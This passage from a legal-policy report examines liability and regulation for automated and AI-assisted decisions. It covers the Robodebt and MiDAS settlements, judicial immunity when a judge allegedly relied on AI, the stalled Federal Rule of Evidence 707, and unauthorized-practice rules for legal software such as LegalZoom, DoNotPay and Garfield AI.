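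In June 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of the refunds. He called the episode a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two class members sought to reopen the settlement to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. They would have to show that officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and were at least reckless about the harm. In 2025, the government agreed to pay more without admitting liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

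On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved the new deal, worth up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. People from whom the government collected money on an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750, and those who paid nothing but can show some loss can take A$1,000. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with caps of A$20,000 for distress and A$50,000 for personal injury. Relatives can also claim if a debt contributed to someone's death and the death caused them a psychiatric illness.

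About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. SBS puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, which seems to include the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, much of which was never paid. The two settlements total about A$660 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the claims administrator currently expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and individual payments from mid-2028, thirteen years after the program began.

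### How MiDAS found fraud without a human

Michigan's agency began developing its MiDAS software with private contractors in 2011 and wanted it to decide as many parts of a claim as possible. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the software cost $52 million. Government Technology reported that MiDAS decided fraud cases without human backup from 1 October 2013, and that some of the claims it examined dated back to 2007.

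A case began with a discrepancy in the records. Some discrepancies came from averaging much like Australia's, because employers reported wages quarterly and claimants reported theirs weekly. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the eight spent on benefits.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account, and applied a logic tree, a branching set of fixed rules, to the result. Certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The system could then intercept the claimant's tax refund and garnish wages, taking part of each paycheck, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

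Fraud requires intent, and silence is poor evidence of it, because a person may not have seen the question. The British Nationality Act program had a similar fault in its handling of abandoned babies, but its programmers noticed and corrected it. In Michigan nobody checked the result before the state acted on it. The AI Incident Database quotes a federal appeals court's conclusion that MiDAS "did not allow for a fact-based adjudication" or give claimants a chance to present evidence. Fuller's definition of adjudication depends on that chance, so by his definition MiDAS was not adjudicating.

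### Michigan's review of its own cases

The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months. It then re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed, and published the results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
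|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

News reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) describes the source of that figure, an earlier review of 22,427 cases. The full review of computer-only cases lowered the rate to 85%.

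Cases handled by investigators were wrong much less often, though the computer may have sent them different kinds of cases from those it closed itself. Almost 10,000 fraud findings were still wrong despite staff involvement. An official who starts with a computer's accusation and an averaged wage figure may have little other evidence.

A reversed fraud finding did not always mean that the claimant was owed money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Its own earlier figures make this hard to accept in full. Partway through the review of cases that staff had handled, its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages, a method that the US Department of Labor had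 disallowed. If an average is the only evidence of an overpayment, it does not establish whether the claimant was overpaid.

The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants also brought a class action in 2015, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that they had sued in time, and in 2022 it allowed them to seek damages from the state for violating the Michigan constitution. The state settled for $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people share the money, their lawyers reported in Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, so the average is below $6,700 before fees. About 40,000 people were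 accused, according to the AI Incident Database, but only those whose pay or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015 could claim.

The agency has since agreed to a larger settlement of $55 million, described in FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment agency will pay $55M to workers under class-action settlement*. That case concerns money the agency collected between March 2020 and April 2024 after overpaying people during the pandemic, not MiDAS's fraud findings.

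### Phillips v. Parlade

In August 2023 a Nevada family court judge, Mari Parlade, denied five motions by T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer, in his own divorce case. She did so in a single order that called them frivolous. Yona's *No Can Sue* reports that her reason was that the motions lacked a phrase local rules require, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips had included the phrase, but not in capital letters. He concluded that an AI program had searched for the exact text and that Parlade had not checked the result.

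This is weak evidence, because an ordinary word search or a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake. Berman (2026) observes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies* that nothing in the federal decision indicates that Parlade used AI. The federal court did not have to find out whether he had, because it asked only whether Phillips could sue if his allegation were true.

American judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial acts, even when they act in error or with malice. Phillips argued that a judge who relies wholly on AI, "without any discretionary human thought", has unlawfully delegated the decision and so has performed no judicial act. He also argued that the judge in his case had acted in the clear absence of all jurisdiction, the other recognised exception to immunity.

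On 12 August 2026 the federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected both points and dismissed the case with prejudice, so he cannot bring it again. Whether an act is judicial depends on four questions:

1. Is it a normal judicial function?
2. Did the events occur in the judge's chambers?
3. Did the dispute centre on a case pending before the judge?
4. Did it arise from dealings with the judge in his or her official capacity?

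Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute centred on Phillips's own case, and he did not allege that anything had happened outside chambers. He cited no authority to support his argument on jurisdiction. The test's four questions concern the kind of act and its setting, not how the judge reached the decision, so a ruling that a judge copied from a chatbot is as much a judicial act as one the judge spent a week considering.

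Phillips's argument has some force, because immunity is meant to let judges use their own judgment without fear of the losing side, and that reason doesn't apply to a judge who exercises none. But an exception would be hard to administer. A court would have to question the judge about what she had read and how long she had thought, and any losing party could demand this by alleging that a machine wrote the ruling.

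Navarro's decision doesn't bind other courts, but it fits the older cases. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court protected an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter without holding a hearing. In July 2026 a federal judge found a former Georgia judge immune from a lawsuit by a young woman she had jailed to address the woman's "daddy issues" (Manins, 2026, *Embattled ex-judge beats lawsuit by woman jailed over ‘daddy issues’*). Judges lose this protection when there is no real judicial act. Reason's *Michigan judge can be sued for livestreaming a mock hearing* (2026) describes how an appeals court refused to protect a judge who had staged a hearing for a 15-year-old who fell asleep on a field trip.

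### Appeal and discipline

Litigants in Phillips's position can still appeal, petition a higher court for a writ of mandamus (an order telling a judge to perform a legal duty), or complain to the body that disciplines judges, as the law professor Eugene Volokh notes in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered* (2026).

An appeals court can overturn a ruling and also take the judge off the case. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that one of his orders, which was full of errors, contained AI-generated text. On 22 October 2026 an appeals court vacated his injunction against a state law restricting diversity programs and reassigned the case. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Wingate's orders included invented quotations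 and a nonexistent case.

New York may make discipline more predictable. State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill in November 2026 that would treat a judge's citation of invented statutes or cases as misconduct, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how far the judge was to blame and whether the error affected the outcome. Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session.

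Both remedies work best against obvious mistakes. The other side's lawyer can find out in a minute that a cited case does not exist. If a judge signs a draft without reading it, and the draft cites real cases and reaches a plausible result, the losing party may have no reason to suspect anything, and an appeal court will examine only whether the ruling was right.

### Who pays for a wrong decision

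When an agency's software makes a mistake, the person wrongly accused pays first, sometimes for years. Taxpayers pay later, and the officials responsible rarely do. In Australia the claimants expected the government to be liable for its employees' wrongdoing, and Beach thought that liability would not have been difficult to establish. In Michigan, four claimants sued agency supervisors personally in a separate federal case. The appeals court ruled for the supervisors in 2023 because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. That requirement helps officials who introduce a new kind of automation, since courts will seldom have ruled on it yet.

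A wrong court ruling harms the losing party, who must pay for an appeal or accept the result, while the judge risks only embarrassment and, occasionally, discipline.

American courts generally give arbitrators immunity like that of judges, and in *Corey v. New York Stock Exchange* (1982) a federal appeals court extended it to the exchange that had organised the arbitration. England's Arbitration Act 1996 protects arbitrators unless they act in bad faith. If a court annuls an award, the parties may have to pay for a second arbitration. An institution that let software decide its cases could invoke *Corey*, but a company that only sold it the software would have a less certain argument.

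The law is least settled for vendors. In Michigan, FAST Enterprises supplied and configured the MiDAS software, while CSG Government Solutions managed the project. The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so private companies can't normally violate it, but Judge David Lawson ruled that the claimants could sue both companies as state actors. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*, he relied on the fact that their employees worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and reported to a state manager. FAST objected that the agency had treated silence as fraud before the company arrived. Lawson agreed but kept FAST in the case because it may have helped write the questionnaires. He had also refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, which kept the companies' possible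 losses small.

The liability of companies that sell language models is even less clear. A lawyer facing discipline over AI errors in her brief sued court officials and OpenAI. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York found the officials immune and declined to rule on the product-liability claims against OpenAI, according to Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney’s AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026). In 1990 Susskind thought that such uncertainty discouraged the makers of expert systems, but it has not stopped today's AI companies from selling their models to lawyers.

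### Did liability slow adoption?

| Milestone | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Working system | Early 2015, as a pilot | October 2013, after two years of development |
| Official permission | Minister in February 2015, Cabinet by May; no statute | 2011, by the agency's own decision |
| Routine use | July 2015 | October 2013 |
| Deciding role | July 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
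| First settlement payments | 2022 | 2024 |

Robodebt and MiDAS both took a deciding role as soon as they entered routine use, which none of the expert systems or sentencing scores did. Robodebt reached that point less than six months after the minister's signature. The threat of damages had little effect on that timetable, since the first settlement payments came seven years after Robodebt began and more than ten years after MiDAS did. The expected benefits came much sooner. Australia counted its savings in the 2015 budget, and Michigan's fund of penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

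These two cases can't disprove the claim that liability slows adoption, because they are well known for having gone wrong. An agency whose lawyers talked it out of a similar project would have caused no scandal and left few records. Liability may also weigh more on private companies, which can't pass damages on to taxpayers. The claim is weaker for courts, because judges hardly ever face damages. The legal rule against delegation and the prospect of reversal do more to keep judges from handing over their decisions.

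Lawsuits had a clearer effect on how long the systems lasted. The Australian government gave up averaging when it conceded Amato's case. Michigan's agency had already switched off automatic fraud decisions when it settled a federal suit in February 2017, but the settlement committed it to that change, as WKAR's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reported. Michigan kept using MiDAS for other work, while trained staff made the fraud decisions.

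## Admissibility: the proposed US rule on machine-generated evidence

Loomis could not use the rules of admissibility to challenge his COMPAS score at sentencing, but those rules do apply at trial. In 2023 a committee of federal judges and lawyers began working on a rule for AI conclusions presented without an expert. In May 2026 it decided not to advance the rule.

### Rule 702 and the missing expert

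Ordinary witnesses testify about what they saw or heard, while experts may also give opinions. Jurors often can't tell whether an expert's opinion is sound, so the judge screens it first. The Supreme Court set the modern standard in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which told federal judges to consider whether the expert's method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it.

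Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony:

1. will help the judge or jury;
2. rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. applies those methods reliably to the case.

If an expert relies on an AI program, the judge examines the program as part of the expert's method. The difficulty arises when no expert testifies. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that witness (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). A party can also submit computer output with a written certificate instead of a live witness, but the certificate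 shows only that the output is authentic, not that it is correct.

The rule against hearsay doesn't fill the gap either, because it covers only statements by people. It generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, since nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

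### What Rule 707 would require

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. According to Law360's report of the text, the rule would apply if a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and if Rule 702 would govern the same conclusion from a witness. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule would exempt basic scientific instruments.

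*AI in the Courtroom*, by the law firm Steptoe, gives the example of a fraud defendant who offers an AI-produced accounting report. To take a smaller case, suppose a building firm sues its former bookkeeper for theft. The office manager uploads 10,000 payments to an AI program, which flags 244 of them as probably fraudulent, and the firm wants the manager to show the jury the printout. A forensic accountant who testified to the same conclusion would have to satisfy Rule 702, so Rule 707 would apply to the printout.

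The firm could easily show that the analysis would help jurors, since few of them can examine 10,000 payments. On the second requirement, the judge would ask whether the firm uploaded all its accounts, including any refunds that explain the odd payments. On the third, a developer's tests on hospital billing would be weak evidence of how well the program analyzes a builder's accounts. The fourth concerns this particular run, for example whether the manager matched the firm's spending categories to the program's.

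The program's error rate would matter too. Say that it catches 90% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags only 2% of honest ones, and that 50 of the 10,000 payments are fraudulent:

- fraudulent payments flagged = 0.9 × 50 = 45
- honest payments flagged = 0.02 × 9,950 = 199
- share of flagged payments that are fraudulent = 45 ÷ 244 = 18%

A jury that heard only that the program clears 98% of honest payments could easily take the 244 as proof of theft. An accountant could explain the mistake under cross-examination, but the office manager probably could not.

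### From first draft to refusal

The first draft went before the committee on 8 November 2024. Its exemption was meant to spare parties pointless arguments over reliable everyday output, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) gave thermometers and spreadsheet averages as examples. According to a timeline in Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committees on federal court rules, approved publication on 10 June.

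The comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. No comments had arrived by the meeting of 5 November, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) eventually received more than 70 and heard witnesses on 15 and 29 January.

On 7 May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule and then decided not to publish the new version. James Dever, the judge who chairs the Standing Committee, had suggested that technology experts examine it first. Furman's 17 May report for the Standing Committee's June meeting listed the rule for information only, so the project returned to study without a vote there.

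### Objections and replies

The plaintiffs' side and the business side both criticised the published text. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents trial lawyers who mostly act for plaintiffs, doubted that courts would apply the rule consistently. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, had argued that judges' good sense would confine the rule to output that approximates human thinking. The association replied that a Google Maps result is very different from a mercury thermometer reading, and that the thermometer, one of the committee's own examples, is not even a machine-generated device. According to Furman, most commenters also thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

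The Washington Legal Foundation, a law centre that promotes free enterprise, had the opposite worry. Its *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony because its text undermined its aim. Setting conditions for admitting AI evidence without an expert can seem to invite parties to leave the expert out. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

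Who is right depends on what judges do now. If most of them already reject a printout that no expert supports, Rule 707 would give parties a new way to get it admitted. If most admit it after a brief look, the rule would make admission harder. Bellin's account of the existing rules supports Roth, but it describes what the rules permit, not how often judges admit such evidence.

Justice Department prosecutors would have to meet the new test whenever they offered evidence covered by the proposed rule. The department, which dissented in 2025, and the federal public defenders both sent the committee written comments for the May 2026 meeting. Some groups wanted to wait because they saw no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College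 of Trial Lawyers also supported the rule, arguing that parties could otherwise use AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

The May 2026 redraft reflects several of these criticisms. It replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. That largely meets the Washington Legal Foundation's objection. The draft still defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, so a simple spreadsheet formula for predicting loan defaults would seem to qualify.

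The draft also tells judges to usually exclude the output of a program whose workings nobody can explain, but an expert can get it admitted by describing how developers trained the program and showing that it has a low error rate. Judge Peck took a similar approach to predictive coding, caring more about measured results than about the mathematics. The draft's approach may be hard to apply to a language model, which can perform well on a test of standard accounts and badly on an unusual one.

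Cross-examination is still difficult after a judge admits the evidence. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a business-side group, urged the committee to ask whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to question. The draft suggests that opponents could show inconsistencies, and the bookkeeper's lawyer might do this by running the same payments through the program twice and getting different lists. It also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a result is reliable because a machine produced it. I doubt that a warning would help jurors much with the 244 payments, since it wouldn't tell them that only 18% were fraudulent.

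Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Judges would then exclude these unless an exception applied, as they already do with people's statements. An alert that a bank's software generated in the ordinary course of business might be admitted as a business record, while a report that the building firm ordered for its lawsuit probably would not. The committee thought hearsay a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, which a program can't undergo. But hearsay law also has many ways to admit statements from unavailable speakers, which weakens this objection.

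### The October session with experts

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are convincing fabrications made with AI. Markus Brinsa, who writes about AI, describes the panel in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic recordings.

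Deepfakes raise a separate issue from Rule 707 because a forger, unlike the building firm, hides the use of AI. The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c) to address them. Under that draft, a party that calls a recording a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering it would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic.

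The committee is holding this draft in reserve because it has seen few cases. In a Federal Judicial Center survey in early 2026, 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied reported a deepfake challenge. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa recounts one Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to a federal indictment, though nobody has established that the informant used AI.

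The session appears to have produced no decision on Rule 707. In an abstract posted the same day, Bellin writes that the federal proposal did not survive public comment. An undated Law360 article that had appeared by early November is headlined *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, which also suggests that the proposal has stalled. Furman's report had left the rule open for revision, so the committee has suspended it but hasn't formally abandoned it.

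### The earliest possible date

After the advisory committee gives final approval, a federal rule still needs the approval of the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference (the federal courts' policy-making body) and the Supreme Court, which sends it to Congress by 1 May. It takes effect on 1 December unless Congress intervenes. In Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), published that May, the estimate was that any version was more than three years away. The usual calendar gives 1 December 2029:

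| Stage | First attempt | Earliest second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee approves a draft | 2 May 2025 | By May 2027 |
| Standing Committee approves publication | 10 June 2025 | June 2027 |
| Public comment | August 2025 to February 2026 | August 2027 to February 2028 |
| Advisory committee's final vote | 7 May 2026, not advanced | May 2028 |
| Standing Committee and Judicial Conference approve | Not reached | June and September 2028 |
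| Supreme Court sends the rule to Congress | Not reached | By 1 May 2029 |
| Rule takes effect | Not reached | 1 December 2029 |

If the first draft had gone through without setbacks, the rule would have taken effect on 1 December 2027. Publishing the redraft in August 2026 would have moved that date to 2028, and waiting for the experts added another year. According to Brinsa, Furman said a one-year delay was reasonable to get the rule right.

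A rule can stall late in the process even when it has broad support. In May 2026 the committee voted 7–2 for a change that would make it harder for prosecutors to use a defendant's past convictions. The Justice Department and nearly all the comments supported it. Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag* reports that the Judicial Conference's senior executive arm then intervened and the department withdrew its support.

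For AI conclusions offered as evidence, the four milestones stand as follows:

| Milestone | AI conclusions as trial evidence |
|---|---|
| Working system | In use before the committee began work in 2023 |
| Official permission | With an expert, under Rule 702; without one, no specific rule before December 2029 |
| Routine use | No reliable figures |
| Deciding role | None, since the judge decides whether to admit the evidence and the jury decides what it proves |

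Trial judges can still rule on AI evidence under the existing rules while the proposed rule is pending. In June 2026, the law firm Baker Botts expected that the federal court for eastern Virginia would not adopt uniform AI rules before the national judiciary did, and advised lawyers to raise AI issues early in each case.

### Evidence for the judge and tools used by the judge

Rule 707's delay is weak evidence that AI will be slow to take on judges' work, because the rule applies only to evidence that a party offers, not to tools that a judge uses in chambers. Suppose the bookkeeper's case had no jury, and the judge privately uploaded the same 10,000 payments to the same program. Rule 707 would require the firm to prove the program reliable before using it in court, but it would not require the same of the judge, and the bookkeeper might never learn that the judge had used it.

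Other rules limit where a judge's facts come from. Codes of conduct generally forbid judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own, and an appeal court can overturn findings that the trial evidence does not support. These rules do not require anyone to measure the accuracy of a program that summarises the evidence or drafts the reasons.

Judges are already using generative AI while the committee considers the proposed rule. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges using it to draft jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used it during a hearing to research a point that had come up. Legal research of this kind has never counted as evidence, whether the judge uses a book or a chatbot.

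The rule's timetable is therefore a poor guide to how quickly judges will adopt AI as decision support. It is more useful for estimating how long AI might take to get formal permission to decide cases, if that permission had to come through federal court rules. Rule 707 could take effect no earlier than five years after its first draft, and its subject is much narrower than letting a program decide cases. Congress could give that permission faster by statute, though the Constitution might still prevent it.

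Some of the committee's concerns would also apply to an AI judge. The May redraft tells courts to consider whether a system's training data suits the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. A court that planned to let software decide small claims would need answers to the same questions. Cross-examination matters less there, because nobody cross-examines a human judge either. The losing party relies on the judge's written reasons and a right of appeal.

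## Professional rules: software and the unauthorized practice of law

Unauthorized practice of law means providing legal services without the licence a jurisdiction requires. Licensing rules apply when someone with a legal problem looks for help, much earlier than Rule 707, which concerns what a party may put before a jury.

### Who licenses lawyers and what only they may do

Each American state licenses its own lawyers, usually under the supervision of its highest court, and most applicants need a law degree and must pass the bar exam. In Texas, a committee appointed by the state Supreme Court enforces the ban on unlicensed practice, according to the House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), an analysis for state legislators. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorises solicitors' firms. People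 may represent themselves in both countries, so the rules restrict those who help them.

Practising law is harder to define. In the 1990s the Texas definition included "any service requiring the use of legal skill or knowledge", which, read literally, would cover many newspaper columns. New York's highest court took a narrower view in 1967, when it refused to ban the bestseller *How to Avoid Probate*. As Fischer recounts in *Policing the Self-Help Legal Market*, the court held that practising law means advising particular clients, whereas a book gives every reader the same text. Texas courts disagreed, ruling against sellers of will forms in 1969 and, in 1992, against someone who had written a will-writing manual. A program that asks questions and fills in a will from the answers falls somewhere between a book and an adviser.

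### Quicken Family Lawyer in Texas

Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a consumer program with more than 100 legal forms and instructions for completing them. The Texas Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee took the company to federal court in 1997. The committee had six lawyers and three lay members, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*.

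On 22 January 1999 Judge Barefoot Sanders ruled that selling the program was practising law, and he then banned its sale in Texas. According to Fischer, Sanders was concerned that buyers would trust the forms because Parsons advertised them on the packaging as the work of expert attorneys and valid in 49 states. Parsons included a disclaimer that the program could not decide which form suited a user, but it was not on the box, and after the first use people had to find it in the Help menu.

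Sanders told the company to take any complaint to the legislature. The 1999 session had just begun, which was lucky because the Texas legislature meets in regular session for only 140 days every second year. Parsons sent a witness to support a bill exempting self-help products, and no witness opposed it. Supporters pointed out that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about such products. Opponents objected to "cyber lawyers", videos in which lawyers or actors asked the user questions and gave an opinion on the answers. They thought anyone offering that service should need a licence.

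The legislature exempted software whose makers "clearly and conspicuously" state that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and made the change effective immediately. The Fifth Circuit court of appeals lifted the ban on 29 June, just over five months after Sanders's ruling, in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999).

The exemption is still in force, according to TexasLawHelp's *Limits on Non-Lawyer Help in Court Cases*. The opponents' description of a cyber lawyer fits a modern chatbot much better than it fitted a program of forms, but the exemption does not limit what the software can do. A chatbot company with a prominent label would therefore have a good argument that the exemption covers it in Texas.

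### LegalZoom, state by state

LegalZoom sells documents that its website generates from a customer's answers to a questionnaire. The ABA Journal reported that Todd Janson, who had paid $121.95 for a will, joined a class action in Missouri accusing the company of practising law. According to Bloomberg BNA's *LegalZoom Fought the North Carolina Bar and LegalZoom Won*, the judge strongly suggested in 2011 that it was, and LegalZoom settled by paying the plaintiffs' lawyers and changing parts of its site. In Washington State, the company paid $20,000 in costs.

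South Carolina's Supreme Court cleared LegalZoom of the unauthorized practice of law. The court's referee found that the software copied customers' answers into documents word for word and, like a "mail merge" program, exercised no judgment, according to the ABA Journal's *Latest legal victory has LegalZoom poised for growth*. The article also reports a settlement in California, dismissals in Alabama and Ohio, and a case still open in Arkansas. The referee's reasoning would not help a chatbot company, whose product chooses the arguments and writes the text.

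The longest dispute was in North Carolina. The State Bar cleared LegalZoom in 2003, the ABA Journal reported, but sent it a cease-and-desist letter in 2008 and refused to register its prepaid legal plan in 2010. LegalZoom then sued the bar. Under the settlement of 22 October 2015, the bar accepted that the interactive software was not the practice of law as long as LegalZoom let customers see the document or a blank template, had North Carolina lawyers vet its forms, and warned customers that the forms did not replace a lawyer's advice. The settlement also ended a federal antitrust suit that the company had recently filed against the bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Allows LegalZoom to Offer Legal Services in N.C* (2015). It came seven years after the cease-and-desist letter, and its terms were much like those that Texas had enacted in one spring.

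### DoNotPay and Upsolve

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against the company. The complaint alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer and had hired no attorneys to check its legal work, according to an FTC press release. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, the ABA Journal reported. It agreed to pay $193,000, warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that its service could replace a professional. The FTC made the order final in January 2025.

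The FTC's case was not about licensing, so a company could satisfy the order with good test results even though no test result would get its program a law licence.

Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, wanted to train non-lawyer volunteers to give free advice on answering debt-collection lawsuits. This would have broken the state's licensing law, so in 2022 Upsolve and a pastor, John Udo-Okon, sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech. Judge Paul Crotty agreed that they would probably win, because the state was restricting speech according to its content, and blocked enforcement against them. In *Upsolve CA2 Decision* (2025), dated 9 September, the Second Circuit appeals court agreed that the law regulated speech but held that the state had to meet an easier test than the one Crotty had applied. The district court ruled for New York on 5 March 2026, according to the law blog The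 Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

Shapiro reports in *Amicus Brief* that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which is now back before the appeals court. After more than four years, the volunteers still can't legally give the advice. Upsolve's advisers are people, but a software company that defended a chatbot's answers as free speech would probably face the same precedent.

### Garfield AI in England

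On 6 May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that serves clients entirely through an AI assistant. It helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, at prices starting from £2, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* (2025). Named solicitors remain accountable for its work, according to Scottish Legal News' *First AI-driven law firm approved by regulator*. The SRA said the system would not propose case law, an area where language models are prone to inventing sources.

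The SRA needed no new statute because it licensed a firm, Garfield, with solicitors it could discipline if the software failed. In February 2026 it approved a second AI firm, LawFairy, which handles immigration questions. Thomas (2026) writes in *Future of law* that no other country currently takes this approach. American states generally prohibit nonlawyers from owning law firms, which makes it harder for a software company to copy Garfield there.

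### Opinion 512 and invented citations

American lawyers can use AI, but they are responsible for the result. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, set out their duties in Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024. National Law Review's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* (2024) lists them, from competence and confidentiality to supervision and fees. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits and check its output as closely as the task requires. They need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes prompting a program to draft a pleading may charge for that time and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the work used to take.

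The ABA's opinions interpret model rules that most states have adopted in some form. State regulators enforce their own versions, and the ABA itself cannot punish anyone. Judges can separately sanction lawyers over court filings. In June 2023, a year before the opinion, a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief with six cases that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them. By March 2026, American courts had caught lawyers filing invented material in hundreds of cases, according to Mondaq's *California Takes Significant Step Forward to Regulate the Use of AI*.

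These sanctions enforce only part of the opinion, because an opposing lawyer rarely learns that someone pasted a client's medical records into a chatbot or billed three hours for twenty minutes' work.

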